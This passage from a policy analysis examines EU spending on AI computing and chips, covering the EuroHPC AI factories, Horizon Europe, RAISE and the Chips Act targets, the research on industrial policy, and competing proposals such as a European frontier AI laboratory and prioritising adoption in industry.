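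EuroHPC has been slower to measure results. Users must send it a report when their allotted time ends, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. But one of its 2026 calls, copied on the site of EU Funding Assistance, asks the winning consortium to "identify and collect" common indicators of the factories' impact. EuroHPC had already chosen all 19 factories by then, so the indicators are coming late, as they did for the Apply AI Strategy.

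### Grants for AI research

For salaries, as opposed to computing time, most researchers turn to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which has about €95 billion for 2021–2027. Digital Europe, a smaller programme of about €8 billion, pays for putting technology into use, including part of the cost of EuroHPC's machines. The Commission has long said that it invests €1 billion a year in AI through the two programmes together. In October 2025, however, it said it would double Horizon Europe's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion, which implies that Horizon Europe alone was already spending about €1.5 billion. Both statements can be true if officials count differently, since a project on crop diseases that uses a neural network may or may not be classed as AI research. But such differences make the promise to double spending hard to check. A year before the announcement, the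 EU's auditors had complained about weak tracking of AI projects.

The doubling was part of a strategy for AI in science, whose main new instrument is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. RAISE is meant to pool computing time, data, people and grants for scientists who use or develop AI. The Commission started a pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It assigned €58 million to networks of research groups and to doctoral training. The strategy also set aside €600 million of Horizon money, about ten times that amount, to secure computing time in the gigafactories for researchers and start-ups.

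The Frontier AI Initiative, which covers the Apply AI Strategy's competitions for open frontier models, is closer to the original reason for the gigafactories. In Open Future's *Purpose, Not Power* (2025), Alek Tarkowski welcomed it as an answer to the complaint that Europe was paying for computers "without being clear about its purpose". Tarkowski thought open models were one of the best uses of public computing, but found the Commission vague about how open the models had to be, who would govern them and who could use them.

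The Large AI Grand Challenge, an earlier competition, gives some idea of what to expect. In 2024 it chose four companies, including Tilde, to share €1 million in cash and eight million GPU hours. Even at €1 an hour, the computing time was worth eight times the cash. Tilde produced an open model that covers many smaller European languages, which American developers have little commercial reason to serve well. That is a reasonable result for a small sum, and it has a clear beneficiary, but two million GPU hours per winner was too little to train a frontier model.

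Larger sums depend on the next long-term budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe in 2028–2034, nearly twice the current amount. It also proposed a European Competitiveness Fund of about €234 billion, which would absorb Digital Europe and thirteen other programmes. About €51.5 billion of the fund would go to "digital leadership", which covers AI as well as chips, quantum computers and cybersecurity. Neither proposal fixes an amount for AI.

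None of this money has been agreed yet, because the budget talks of November 2026 ended without a deal. If national leaders cut every programme by 10%, Horizon Europe would lose €17.5 billion and the digital part of the fund about €5 billion. They are unlikely to cut evenly, though, because farmers and poorer regions have governments to defend their programmes, unlike research groups that have not yet applied for grants.

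### Is the money spread too thinly?

Critics often say that European research policy gives too many recipients too little money, and the AI factories look like a good example. The €2.6 billion for 32 factories and antennas averages €81 million each. The first 13 factories named more than 30 "key sectors", including insurance, the gaming industry and "Universe", according to a presentation to ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. Lemke and Schneider found that nine of those 13 covered at least five sectors each, and judged that only the one in Stuttgart had confined itself to industries in which its region was already strong.

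But the computing power is not spread evenly across the sites. In January 2026 EuroHPC counted about 30,000 AI chips in its working machines and another 27,000 in three machines about to start. JUPITER accounts for about 24,000 of the combined 57,000, or 42%. Antennas add help desks in more places but no chips, and EuroHPC describes them as a way to avoid paying for a supercomputer in every country. Pooling the whole €2.6 billion would not have bought a frontier site either, because officials expect a single gigafactory to cost about twice as much.

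Small sites are adequate for small jobs. Luxembourg's planned AI machine will have at least 2,100 chips, according to *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS. That is ample for a start-up with 5,000 GPU hours, but a company with the largest award would need the entire machine for 48 days. Having 19 sites is defensible for one of the factories' stated purposes, helping many small firms, and more staff would probably do more good there than more chips. Most of the sites are too small for the other purpose, training large models, so the criticism that money is spread too thinly applies almost entirely to that one.

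The long lists of sectors are harder to defend. When a host claims seven specialities, the list does little to help a food company in Bologna or a bank in Luxembourg decide where to go, and the host needs staff who understand each speciality.

### Computers without people

Some critics also complain that governments buy machines and forget the engineers, data and software that make them useful. The 2024 competition and the strategy behind RAISE partly support this complaint, since both put far more into computing time than into people. Of the 13 factories that Lemke and Schneider examined, three offered contacts with investors or other funders and one offered money to build a prototype. For five years the EU has been building "data spaces", where organisations in one industry can share data, and Tarkowski similarly complains that they have not delivered.

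The Commission can point to a fair amount of support for skills, applications and users as well as infrastructure. The regulation that renewed EuroHPC in 2021 allowed it up to €900 million from Horizon Europe for technology, applications and skills, alongside nearly €2 billion from Digital Europe, mainly for infrastructure. According to EuroHPC JU's *User Forum Webinar* (2026), the MINERVA project gives AI users expert help, and another project, FF+, has funding for small firms. *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the Barcelona factory made its start-up programme permanent in October 2026, offering mentoring and training as well as computing time. Start-ups can now reach some of these services through a portal owned by Nvidia, although the programme describes its computing as sovereign. Horizon Europe also spends most of its money on people,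 so a comparison limited to computing programmes overstates the gap between spending on infrastructure and spending on people.

The totals don't show that computing time and the money to hire engineers arrive on different schedules. A small firm can get 50,000 GPU hours in four working days but must use them within three months. A Horizon grant to hire the engineers who would use them takes about eight months from the application deadline to a signed contract, and competition for it is fierce. Firms that already have engineers can use the free computing time at once, while firms without them, which presumably need more help, cannot. If officials had made helping firms new to AI their objective, they would probably have combined the computing time and the grant in one application.

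Some of the engineering has also come late. EuroHPC published its decision to fund common software for the AI factories in November 2026, almost two years after it chose the first sites. Companies have had a similar wait for hardware. In the same month, EuroHPC cancelled a tender for an "industrial-grade" supercomputer and approved a new one.

### Results, partners and geography

The third complaint concerns the rules for choosing sites. Kyosovska and Renda checked the first 13 factory sites against data on patents, scientific papers, start-up investment and job advertisements. They found that most sites were outside Europe's leading AI regions and that the places chosen had little history of working together. Cheap electricity does not explain the choice either, since only the sites in Sweden and Finland could expect prices close to those in the United States or China.

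This evidence is good on where the factories are but weaker on whether their location matters. Users work remotely, so a Paris start-up can train a model on a machine in Kajaani, in northern Finland. The most likely explanation for the pattern is that a factory needs national money and an experienced host, and the existing supercomputing centres had both. When a factory is far from AI companies, their engineers lose informal help, such as being able to drop in and ask why a training run keeps crashing. But developers in Paris can get that help from each other, while those in Sofia may have nowhere to get it except a local factory.

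Horizon Europe's rules favour partnerships more openly. A standard collaborative project needs at least three organisations from three countries, and the law reserves at least 3.3% of the budget for increasing participation by countries that win few grants. Consortia can be much larger than the minimum. OpenEuroLLM, which is building open language models for all the EU's languages, began in 2025 with 20 organisations and €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from Digital Europe. That averages less than €2 million per organisation over three years, and one experienced engineer can cost a tenth of that each year. Splitting the work makes sense for collecting text in two dozen languages, but much less for training, which a small team has to run as one job.

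Other EU money goes to single recipients. The European Research Council, which has about €16 billion of Horizon Europe's budget, mostly backs individual scientists, chosen on excellence alone, wherever in Europe they work. The Accelerator backs single companies, as did the 2024 model competition. EuroHPC's published criteria for awarding computing time through its AI routes give no points for the number of partners or their nationality. The complaint therefore applies to the siting of the factories and part of the grant system, but not to the allocation of computing time, where one would expect politics to harm small applicants most.

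### Access as an aim

Defenders of the factories answer all three complaints by arguing that research infrastructure exists to be used. An observatory's managers, for example, let astronomers compete for observing time and hope for discoveries that no ministry could have listed in advance. They don't have to choose between studying galaxies and planets before the observatory is built. By that standard EuroHPC has done well. An evaluation study for the European Commission found it "particularly effective" in building computing infrastructure and giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to it. The Council of the EU also made access central to the June 2024 rules on AI factories, which opened the factories to public and private users.

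The reply is persuasive for the university group working on proteins. Scientists who compete for telescope time accept being judged on scientific merit, and a committee of their peers can usually rank the proposals. An AI factory's users share no such standard, so no panel can say whether a better protein model deserves a node more than an app for vets does. EuroHPC sensibly avoids the comparison by giving each group its own queue. But somebody still had to decide that industry's queue could have 30% of the time, and whether 30% is a better choice than 10% or 60% depends on what the factories are for.

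Access can also be an objective specific enough to show whether it has been met. EuroHPC already promises beginners a decision within two working days. It could add a target for the share of first-time applicants who get the machine they requested, or for the number who return as paying users within a year.

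## Do unclear objectives waste public money? The argument and the record

Critics who say that Europe wastes money on AI because it does not know what it wants seldom set out the whole argument. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The EU's objectives for AI are vague, or nobody has ranked them.
2. Without ranked objectives, officials cannot compare projects or stop bad ones.
3. Public money therefore goes to whatever is visible or politically easy.
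4. This explains Europe's poor results in AI better than other causes do.

Even if the EU spends its AI money badly, that may not be why Europe has so few leading AI companies, because the money is small compared with the funding gap.

### Are the aims vague?

The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act twice before approving it. In its first opinion the board asked, "What level of autonomy is to be achieved and in which domains?" It also found that officials had not established why European cloud companies were losing market share. This is a more serious gap than a missing number, because without knowing the cause, officials can't tell whether more data centres would help. Some governments want rules that would in effect exclude American cloud companies, while others want to keep working with them, as a researcher at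 the think tank interface says in Science|Business' *Industry and observers express concern that isolation could harm Europe's semiconductor industry*.

The best objection is that public money is allocated through fairly precise documents, rather than through speeches and strategies. EuroHPC's gigafactory tender, for instance, gives each criterion an exact weight. The Commission's own checks can also improve a weak proposal before it reaches Parliament.

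But precise weights help only if they follow from a decision about what matters. Bidders can see from EuroHPC's formula how much sovereignty counts, but not why a fairly small price difference should outweigh it. A narrower version of the first premise therefore still holds, which is that political leaders have mostly left the aims unranked, and officials below them have ranked the aims without giving reasons.

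### Can officials compare and stop projects?

Economists who favour industrial policy accept part of the second premise. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik's (2024) review of recent research, *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, argues that governments do not need to pick winners consistently but do need to "let losers go", which requires clear benchmarks, close monitoring and a way to reverse course. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to both Tesla, which survived partly as a result, and Solyndra, a solar cell maker that failed. One failure in such a portfolio is normal. The mistake was to keep backing Solyndra long after it had clearly become unviable, even though everyone knew what the company was supposed to do.

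Officials can also rely on other people's judgement. Scientists rank research proposals, and banks refuse to lend to projects with no customers. A gigafactory that nobody wants to use will run short of private money even if the Commission considers it important for sovereignty.

That would close an empty site, but not one full of customers whom the programme was never meant to serve, because its accounts would look excellent. To close the second kind, officials must have decided beforehand who the site is for. A written minimum would be enough, such as a share of computing time that European firms must be using by the third year, and officials would not need a complete ranking of aims. Ranking matters when they have to choose between two good projects, so the premise is right about comparing projects but overstates what is needed to stop them.

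### Does the money go where it is visible?

Opening a data centre gives politicians more publicity than helping small firms learn to use software, so critics infer that politicians prefer data centres. But a visible project can also be the right one, since private investors may underprovide infrastructure. Clearer objectives wouldn't remove politics either. If the EU made frontier training its first priority, ministers would still lobby to have the training site in their own countries.

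An Italian study gives the critics a better reply than anecdotes do. From the 1990s, Italy subsidised investment by firms in its poorer regions and ranked the applicants by score. Part of the score came from fixed criteria and part from the preferences of regional politicians. The money ran out partway down each list, so Federico Cingano and colleagues could compare firms just above the cut-off with nearly identical firms just below it. The subsidies raised employment by 17% over six years, as Juhász and colleagues report. Cingano's team then estimated what other scoring rules would have done. Using only the fixed criteria would have cut the cost of each new job by 11%, while using only the politicians' preferences would have raised it by 42%. Relative to the politicians' choices, the fixed criteria would therefore have saved:

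1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 37%

The study is evidence that the way governments choose projects affects what they get for their money. But it counted jobs, so it shows waste only if jobs were the goal. If the politicians were also trying to help a declining town or a particular industry, some of the apparent waste was spending on another aim.

### Four earlier programmes

Europe has tried to catch up with American technology before, sometimes with clear aims and sometimes without.

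| Programme | Aim | Public money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus, from 1970 | Airliners that could compete with American ones | About $18 billion in subsidised support, by the American government's count | Overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003, and again from 2019 |
| Quaero, 2005–2013 | A European answer to Google | €99 million from France | Search technology and patents, but no rival to Google |
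| Human Brain Project, 2013–2023 | A computer simulation of the human brain | €406 million from the EU, out of €607 million in total | A brain atlas and shared research tools, but no simulation of a whole brain |
| Gaia-X, from 2019 | A secure European data infrastructure | More than €100 million from Germany | Standards and labels for data services |

Airbus does not fit the critics' argument well. The governments behind it wanted exports, national prestige and factory jobs in each of their countries, and they never ranked these aims. Because the work was shared among countries, wings and fuselage sections had to be flown around Europe. But airlines could refuse to buy the aircraft, so Airbus faced a test that ministers could not change. It shrank its first model, the A300, before building it, because airlines found the original design too large. Damien Neven and Paul Seabright judged in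 1995 that Europe had probably gained from Airbus, largely at the expense of American manufacturers. The World Trade Organization later found that some of the government support for both Airbus and Boeing broke its rules.

Airbus is also a difficult case for the advice to drop failing projects quickly. It won almost no orders for about a year and a half in the mid-1970s, and governments applying a strict benchmark might have ended the programme shortly before its breakthrough in the American market. Governments also backed the A380, a very large airliner with an equally clear commercial goal, but it did not have similar success. Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after delivering 251.

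President Jacques Chirac presented Quaero as Europe's reply to Google and Yahoo. The German government was more interested in research on how computers interpret text and images, and left within two years to start its own programme, Theseus. In 2008 the Commission approved €99 million of French aid as support for research, and the research produced some results. A search engine to match Google would have cost far more in any case. The partners' disagreement about aims did some damage, but it also ended the joint project before either country had spent much.

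The Human Brain Project had the most vivid goal of the four, and that goal caused much of its trouble. Its founder, Henry Markram, had said that scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. Many neuroscientists thought this impossible with existing knowledge, and in 2014 hundreds of them threatened a boycott. The following year, mediators reported that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, and called for changes to its governance and scientific programme. The project then took on the vaguer but better aim of mainly providing tools for other researchers.

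Gaia-X fits the critics' argument best. Some supporters expected a European alternative to Amazon and Microsoft, and others expected common rules for sharing data between existing clouds. The association admitted the American companies as members, which made sense for setting common rules but not for building an alternative to them. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in 2021, complaining that Gaia-X was reinforcing the status quo. European companies' share of their home cloud market had still not recovered by 2025. That is strong evidence of failure if Gaia-X was supposed to win back customers, but market share is nearly irrelevant to whether it succeeded in writing standards.

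Programmes usually become famous by succeeding or failing spectacularly, so the number of successes and failures among these famous cases means little. The cases do suggest that an outside test, such as whether an airline places an order, can matter more than how the aim is worded.

### The Chips Act: a precise target that Europe will miss

In 2021 the Commission set a target for Europe to make at least 20% of the world's "cutting-edge and sustainable" computer chips, by value, by 2030. In 2022 it made this the overall objective of its proposed Chips Act, which took effect in September 2023. The Act supports research and pilot production, lets governments subsidise factories of a kind new to Europe, and sets up a system to monitor shortages. The target had a number and a date, so it appeared to be the kind of objective that critics of AI policy say they want.

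Europe is nevertheless very unlikely to reach the target, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025). The auditors cited a Commission forecast from July 2024 that put the EU's share at 11.7% in 2030. They also found several faults in the target itself.

The Commission had measured the starting point and the goal differently. Its 10% figure for Europe's share in 2020 was the share of revenue across the whole supply chain earned by companies with headquarters in the EU, while the goal concerned advanced chips made in Europe. Chipmakers grade their processes in nanometres, with lower numbers for more advanced ones, and the Commission defined cutting-edge chips as those below 5. In 2020 no European factory could go below 22, so Europe was starting from roughly zero in cutting-edge production.

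Later documents have not settled what to count either. In its 2026 impact assessment for a new Chips Act, the European Commission expects the EU's share of revenue across the supply chain to slip from 11.7% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2030 if policy does not change. It puts the EU's share of world production at 8.1% in 2030, even though European manufacturing capacity is due to grow by 30%. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* gives the current share of production as barely 10.5%. All of these figures are well below the 20% target, so Europe would miss it on either measure, though the choice of measure would matter if Europe were closer.

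As with the EU's 15% target for AI computing, success also depends on how fast everyone else grows. If the market doubles, a region that wants to go from 10% to 20% of it must multiply its own sales by:

(0.20 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 1) = 4

The auditors also estimated that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its production capacity. An earlier EU strategy, from 2013, had failed in the same way. European capacity rose by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share fell because other regions grew faster. The Commission did not fully evaluate that strategy before writing the next one.

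The Commission controlled little of the money either. It announced at least €43 billion of public and other policy-driven investment and expected private companies to match it, for a total of €86 billion. The Commission was responsible for about €4.5 billion, or 5%, of that total. Most of the rest depended on national governments and companies, whose investments it had no mandate to coordinate. The governments that the auditors visited had not said what they would contribute to the 20% target. Officials monitored nine indicators for the research part of the Act, but these had no target values. EU officials also had no power to make Intel build its planned €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, which the company later cancelled.

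The Act's headline target was precise, but meeting it would not have prevented the pandemic chip shortage that led to the law. During the shortage, German car production fell to its 1975 level. Carmakers mostly lacked older, ordinary chips, not cutting-edge ones. In a 2022 survey of European companies, expected demand was greatest for chips of 65 to 90 nanometres. Companies seem to have limited the harm from the target by building what their customers needed. The largest investment under the Act, a factory in Dresden, will not make cutting-edge chips.

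Officials have a partial defence. Pierre Chastanet, who heads the Commission's unit for the chip industry, told a conference in June 2026 that the world market had doubled and that Europe had held its share, as Science|Business reported. That means Europe's sales also doubled, which is significant for an industry that had been losing ground for two decades. The Commission also counts more than €52 billion of public and private commitments to factories. An unrealistic target may have helped to attract that money. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' special report No 12/2025* (2025), national ministers credited the Act with "new momentum". But chip shortages also gave companies a strong reason to expand, and nobody has estimated how much they would have built without the Act.

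### What replaced the 20% target

In the same conclusions, ministers agreed that the next chips strategy should have "clearer, measurable goals". According to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / European Chips Act 2.0* (2026), the objectives in the Commission's first draft were "not clearly defined", particularly the degree of sovereignty that officials wanted for each type of chip. The board rejected the draft in January and approved a revised version with reservations in March. One reservation was that officials had still not properly analysed the risk of putting money in the wrong place.

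The proposal, the European Commission's *framework of measures for strengthening the Union's semiconductor ecosystem* (2026), followed in June. Its two general objectives are to make the supply chain more competitive, for the sake of sovereignty and resilience, and to prepare better for crises. Its three specific objectives concern production, demand from European industry, and information about supply. The impact assessment gives an indicator for each, including the EU's share of revenue in each part of the supply chain, the number of silicon wafers that European factories can process each month, and how many chips each major industry buys. It sets no target value for any of these indicators. The old 20% target remains in a separate law, and the Commission still says the new Act should help meet it.

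Measuring each part of the supply chain separately is an improvement, because a single average hides where Europe is strong and where it is weak. In 2023, Europe earned 27.9% of world revenue from chipmaking equipment, largely thanks to ASML, and 0.8% of the revenue of companies that design chips but do not make them. The Commission could not reach its earlier target, but its new indicators have no target values. Officials in 2031 will therefore be able to report the figures without being able to say whether they are good enough.

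Caution is reasonable because nobody knows the budget. The Commission assumes that the EU will need to spend at least ten times what it now spends on chips. An earlier draft of the Chips Act 2.0 mentioned €120 billion of public and private investment, according to Bits&Chips' *EU Chips Act 2.0 draft drops front-end manufacturing priority*. Frank Bösenberg, who runs the industry network Silicon Saxony, called the proposal a big improvement but, for now, "more a wish list than a real industrial policy". Amandine Reix, a French official, wanted proof of European demand before anyone built the advanced factory that the Commission has made its top priority. Pilot production there could begin between 2030 and 2033.

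### What economists have measured

Europe has run AI programmes since 2018 and still lags, but the lag does not show that the programmes failed. Juhász and colleagues explain why inferring failure from poor performance misled an earlier generation of researchers. Suppose one industry would grow by 1% a year without help and grows by 2% with a subsidy, while a healthy industry grows by 4% without one. The subsidy worked, but the subsidised industry still grew more slowly than the healthy one. This pattern will appear whether governments direct help to real problems or hand out money to their friends.

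Newer studies look for cases in which something outside the industry decided who got help. On the whole, they find that industrial policy moved economic activity in the direction governments wanted, sometimes for decades. Most economists used to expect less favourable results, though a policy can move activity without making a country better off.

Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues (2019) studied a change in EU rules that made some British areas eligible for larger investment subsidies and others for smaller ones. They found that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%, entirely in small firms. Large firms took the money and did no more than they would have done anyway, and productivity did not improve. On this evidence, the programme succeeded if it was meant to create jobs, but not if it was meant to raise productivity.

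Nathan Lane studied the South Korean government's drive in the 1970s to build up heavy industries such as steel and shipbuilding, comparing the chosen industries with other manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The chosen industries increased their output and productivity and became stronger exporters, and industries that bought from them also benefited. But Bruce Blonigen studied steel policies in many countries and found that they tended to harm the exports of steel-using industries in developing countries. The aim of a strong steel industry was equally clear in both cases, so clarity cannot explain the difference.

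Research on American wartime science is relevant to Europe's practice of spreading sites across countries. Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that government research contracts during the Second World War shaped where Americans invented things for decades afterwards, and that the entire long-run effect came from the 5% of places that had been most inventive before the war.

None of these studies isolates the effect of clear aims. That would require comparing similar programmes that differed mainly in how well officials had defined success. South Korea had definite export goals, but it also had cheap state credit and a military government that could punish companies. The Italian study comes closest because it separates fixed criteria from political discretion, but both operated within one programme. Juhász and colleagues recommend clear benchmarks and complain that governments give one instrument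 too many goals. They know the evidence well and their advice is sensible, but no experiment has tested it.

### Other reasons for Europe's AI gap

Private companies made most of the investments that put the United States ahead, so public waste can explain only part of the gap. The €10 billion for seven years of EU-backed supercomputing equals about five days of investment by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. If clearer rules saved the Italian study's 37%, the €3.7 billion would be well worth having, but it would equal only about two days of those companies' investment and would not produce a European company comparable to Google.

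Unclear aims could still do indirect harm if companies delay their own projects until they know what governments will support. This is plausible, particularly for gigafactory bidders, but there is more evidence for the other explanations.

Risk capital is scarce in Europe. Venture capital investment in the EU has been less than a third of the American level, relative to the size of the economy. In its review of the first Chips Act, the European Commission found the shortage was worst for companies that already had a product and needed large sums to grow. It blamed the rules for pension funds and the lack of a single capital market, and said such companies often moved abroad or sold to foreign buyers. That evidence concerns chips, but AI developers need even more money early on.

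Energy prices probably matter less than their place in the debate suggests. Suppose that a 150-megawatt gigafactory runs at full power all year and pays 8 cents more per kilowatt-hour than an American competitor, which is roughly the recent gap for industrial customers. The extra cost is:

150,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × €0.08 ≈ €105 million a year

If the site costs €5 billion and lasts five years, the annual cost before electricity is about €1 billion. More expensive electricity adds about a tenth to that. The increase would matter to a developer, but less than waiting years for a grid connection.

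The same goes for permits. The Commission estimates that design and permits for advanced chip factories take 7.5 months longer in the EU than in competing countries, and that each year of delay adds 5% to the cost. The extra months therefore add about 3%, or €625 million for a €20 billion factory. An AI data centre probably loses more from the same delay because its chips become outdated sooner.

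A fragmented market is harder to measure. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries were equivalent to a tariff of 44% on goods and 110% on services. Its economists infer those barriers from how little the countries trade with each other, so the figures also include the effects of differences in language and taste. Even if the true figures are half as high, new computing centres will not remove the barriers facing a start-up that sells AI to hospitals in 27 health systems.

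Small public budgets also belong on the list, but they fit poorly with the complaint about waste. More money is the remedy for programmes that fail because they are too small, but it makes things worse when programmes fail because nobody knows what they are for.

These causes overlap, and comparing Europe with the United States cannot separate them because the two differ in all of them. Comparisons within Europe would be more useful.

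| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Scarce risk capital | Companies that narrowly won or narrowly missed large public investments: do the winners grow more and stay in Europe? |
| Energy prices | Similar data centres in Sweden and Germany, with the same support |
| Fragmented market | AI products that cross borders easily, such as coding tools, against those that do not, such as tools for hospitals |
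| Small budgets | Large and small awards under the same scoring rules |
| Slow procedures | Similar projects inside and outside the planned zones for faster permits |
| Unclear aims | Programmes with similar budgets and users, sorted by whether officials wrote down a test of success before they began |

For the last comparison, researchers would have to sort the programmes by how clear their aims were before looking at the results, because a failed programme's aims tend to look confused in hindsight. Officials may also write clearer aims for easier tasks, in which case good results wouldn't show that clear aims helped. A better test would be to have two panels judge the same applications for computing time, with only one panel given ranked aims, and then track what the applicants achieve. EuroHPC receives enough applications to try this at small cost.

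### The case for buying computers early

Defenders of the gigafactories also argue that buying computing power makes sense even while the aims are unsettled. Nobody knows whether Europe will most need to train its own models, run foreign ones or do science with them, but all three require computing power, so buying it now keeps every possibility open. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value".

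This argument is stronger than usual under current conditions. The European Commission expects demand for data centre capacity in the EU to quadruple between 2025 and 2030. It also cites industry estimates that for much of 2026 factories could supply only about three-quarters of the advanced AI chips that customers wanted, and it expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. A government that decides in 2028 that it needs a large cluster might have to wait behind American companies, or might get nothing if the United States had restricted exports in the meantime.

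Against this, the price of a given amount of computing power falls quickly. Suppose it falls by 30% a year, which is not far from the long-run trend for AI chips. Computers that cost €100 million today would cost, two years from now:

€100 million × 0.7 × 0.7 = €49 million

Buying early is therefore worthwhile only if two years of use, plus the insurance against a shortage, is worth more than €51 million. If there is also an even chance that the government will not need the computers at all, the expected cost of waiting falls to half of €49 million, or €24.5 million, and buying early has to be worth more than €75.5 million. A laboratory with a model ready to train could easily get that much value from buying early, but a site that spends its first two years looking for users could not.

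The theory behind the argument also supports the opposite conclusion from the one its defenders draw. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that waiting is often valuable when an investment is hard to reverse and the future is unclear. Chips are a good example of such an investment because they lose their value quickly.

Other parts of a data centre keep their value much better than chips. Land, a permit, a grid connection and trained staff will be useful with whatever chips exist in 2030, and they take longest to get. A government that is unsure what it wants could secure those first and buy chips in smaller batches as users appear. EuroHPC's two-phase contracts partly allow this, because consortia will choose most of their processors later. But each site must reach a large minimum size in its first phase, even if no one knows who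 will use it.

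## Rival proposals for what Europe should aim at

On 30 November 2026 the Commission's envoy for industrial AI urged Europe to concentrate on using AI in industry. Two days later seven governments and the Commission launched a laboratory for frontier research. Outsiders have been more willing than the Commission to say which aim should come first. Their proposals fall roughly into five groups: a frontier laboratory, adoption in industry, a complete European technology stack, AI as public infrastructure, and bargaining power.

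### How far European models trail

The strongest public models in late 2026 come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. In mid-2024 the best model from the French company Mistral ranked 11th on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers, according to *CERN for AI*, a report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. When Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, it said the model ranked sixth among open models on the same leaderboard. These ranks do not show how many months behind Europe is, and the newer one is a year old, but nothing suggests that Europe has closed the gap.

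How much this matters depends on price. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a hospital network spends €1 million a year on answers of a certain quality. A year later, the same answers would cost:

€1 million ÷ 13 ≈ €77,000

Much of the disagreement between the five proposals is about which customers Europe should plan for. Customers lose little by not having the newest model if last year's model already does their task well, but they may lose a great deal if only the newest model can do it, such as defending a power grid against attackers who have that model.

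### A European frontier laboratory

Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want Europe to build its own advanced, trustworthy general-purpose AI instead of relying on foreign companies for it. Their best argument is that a competitive cluster costs more than any single European government or company can afford, and that researchers go where the chips are. Spreading the chips over every member state would slow training, so Juijn and colleagues want one hub for researchers and one to five computing campuses.

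They put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years. That would buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each with two AI chips, and pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. By Nvidia's specifications, the hardware has about as much computing power as 1 million H100s. In 2024 they expected this to be competitive with the leading companies by 2026. The Stargate site in New Mexico alone is due to have five times as much computing power by the end of 2028, so the price of keeping up has risen a lot since they made that estimate.

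The think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes four areas of work for the institution: basic research on how models reason, scaling up promising methods, applications, and hardware. Basic research would get at least 25% of spending on computing and staff. That minimum is an equal share among four areas, so it protects basic research from neglect without putting it first. Although the proposal has one headline aim, its long list of examples runs from laboratory robots to managing electricity grids.

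The blueprint handles failure better. It borrows from ARPA, the American agency that funded the early internet and sets fixed time limits for its projects. Programme directors would have to set out success metrics and checkpoints before they got much freedom to spend. The institution could be worthwhile even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Rodrik would approve of the checkpoints, but someone would still have to decide how long to wait for those few programmes to succeed.

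Critics doubt both the technology and the demand for computing capacity. In late 2025 the European Parliament's research service questioned whether more data and computing power would fix the weaknesses of generative AI, Science|Business reported. That doubt looks weaker a year later. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The doubt about demand has held up better. Julia Hess of the think tank interface told Science|Business that Europe had only one frontier laboratory, Mistral, and should start with modest computing capacity.

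Juijn and colleagues reply that Europe should back several neglected approaches at once rather than try to beat American companies with the same methods. They argue that whichever approach works will need a large computing cluster to develop, and that Europe can rent out the chips if none does. The proposal therefore assumes that AI will keep advancing quickly and that new ideas can still overturn the leaders' advantage.

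Governments have now started something much smaller. The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) brings together Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office. It combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years, Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027. That is about 3% of what Juijn and colleagues thought necessary. At their salaries, the private money would pay for:

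€800 million ÷ 5 ÷ €500,000 = 320 people

This is a serious research laboratory, but to train a frontier model it would have to take a very large share of public machines that other people also want.

EFAI also competes with other public schemes. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, runs *Next Frontier AI*, a €125 million contest that funds ten teams from July 2026. It will choose up to three winners in autumn 2028, which should then be ready to raise €1 billion each. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* reports that the agency tells applicants to leapfrog OpenAI instead of catching up with it. According to *Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, the Commission's own contest will select one proposal for a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters that outperforms the best existing systems on a range of tasks. SPRIND is looking for a new method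 while the Commission wants a large model, and since either approach could be right, it is reasonable to try both at this scale.

### Adoption first

Advocates of adoption want European firms and public services to get more work done with AI, whoever made the models. They can point out that frontier developers spend more each year, while customers who wait a year get the same capability for a fraction of the price (see the price figures above). Europe's manufacturers also have data and customers that model developers lack.

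*An Ambitious Agenda for European AI* (2025), from the investment company General Catalyst, acknowledges that Europe cannot compete in every domain and proposes that it lead in adoption. General Catalyst has a financial interest in that goal because it invests in companies that would sell the products, though this doesn't make the argument wrong. BDI and MEDEF's *AI meets industry* (2025), a joint paper by the main German and French employers' federations, singles out robotics, defence and green technology.

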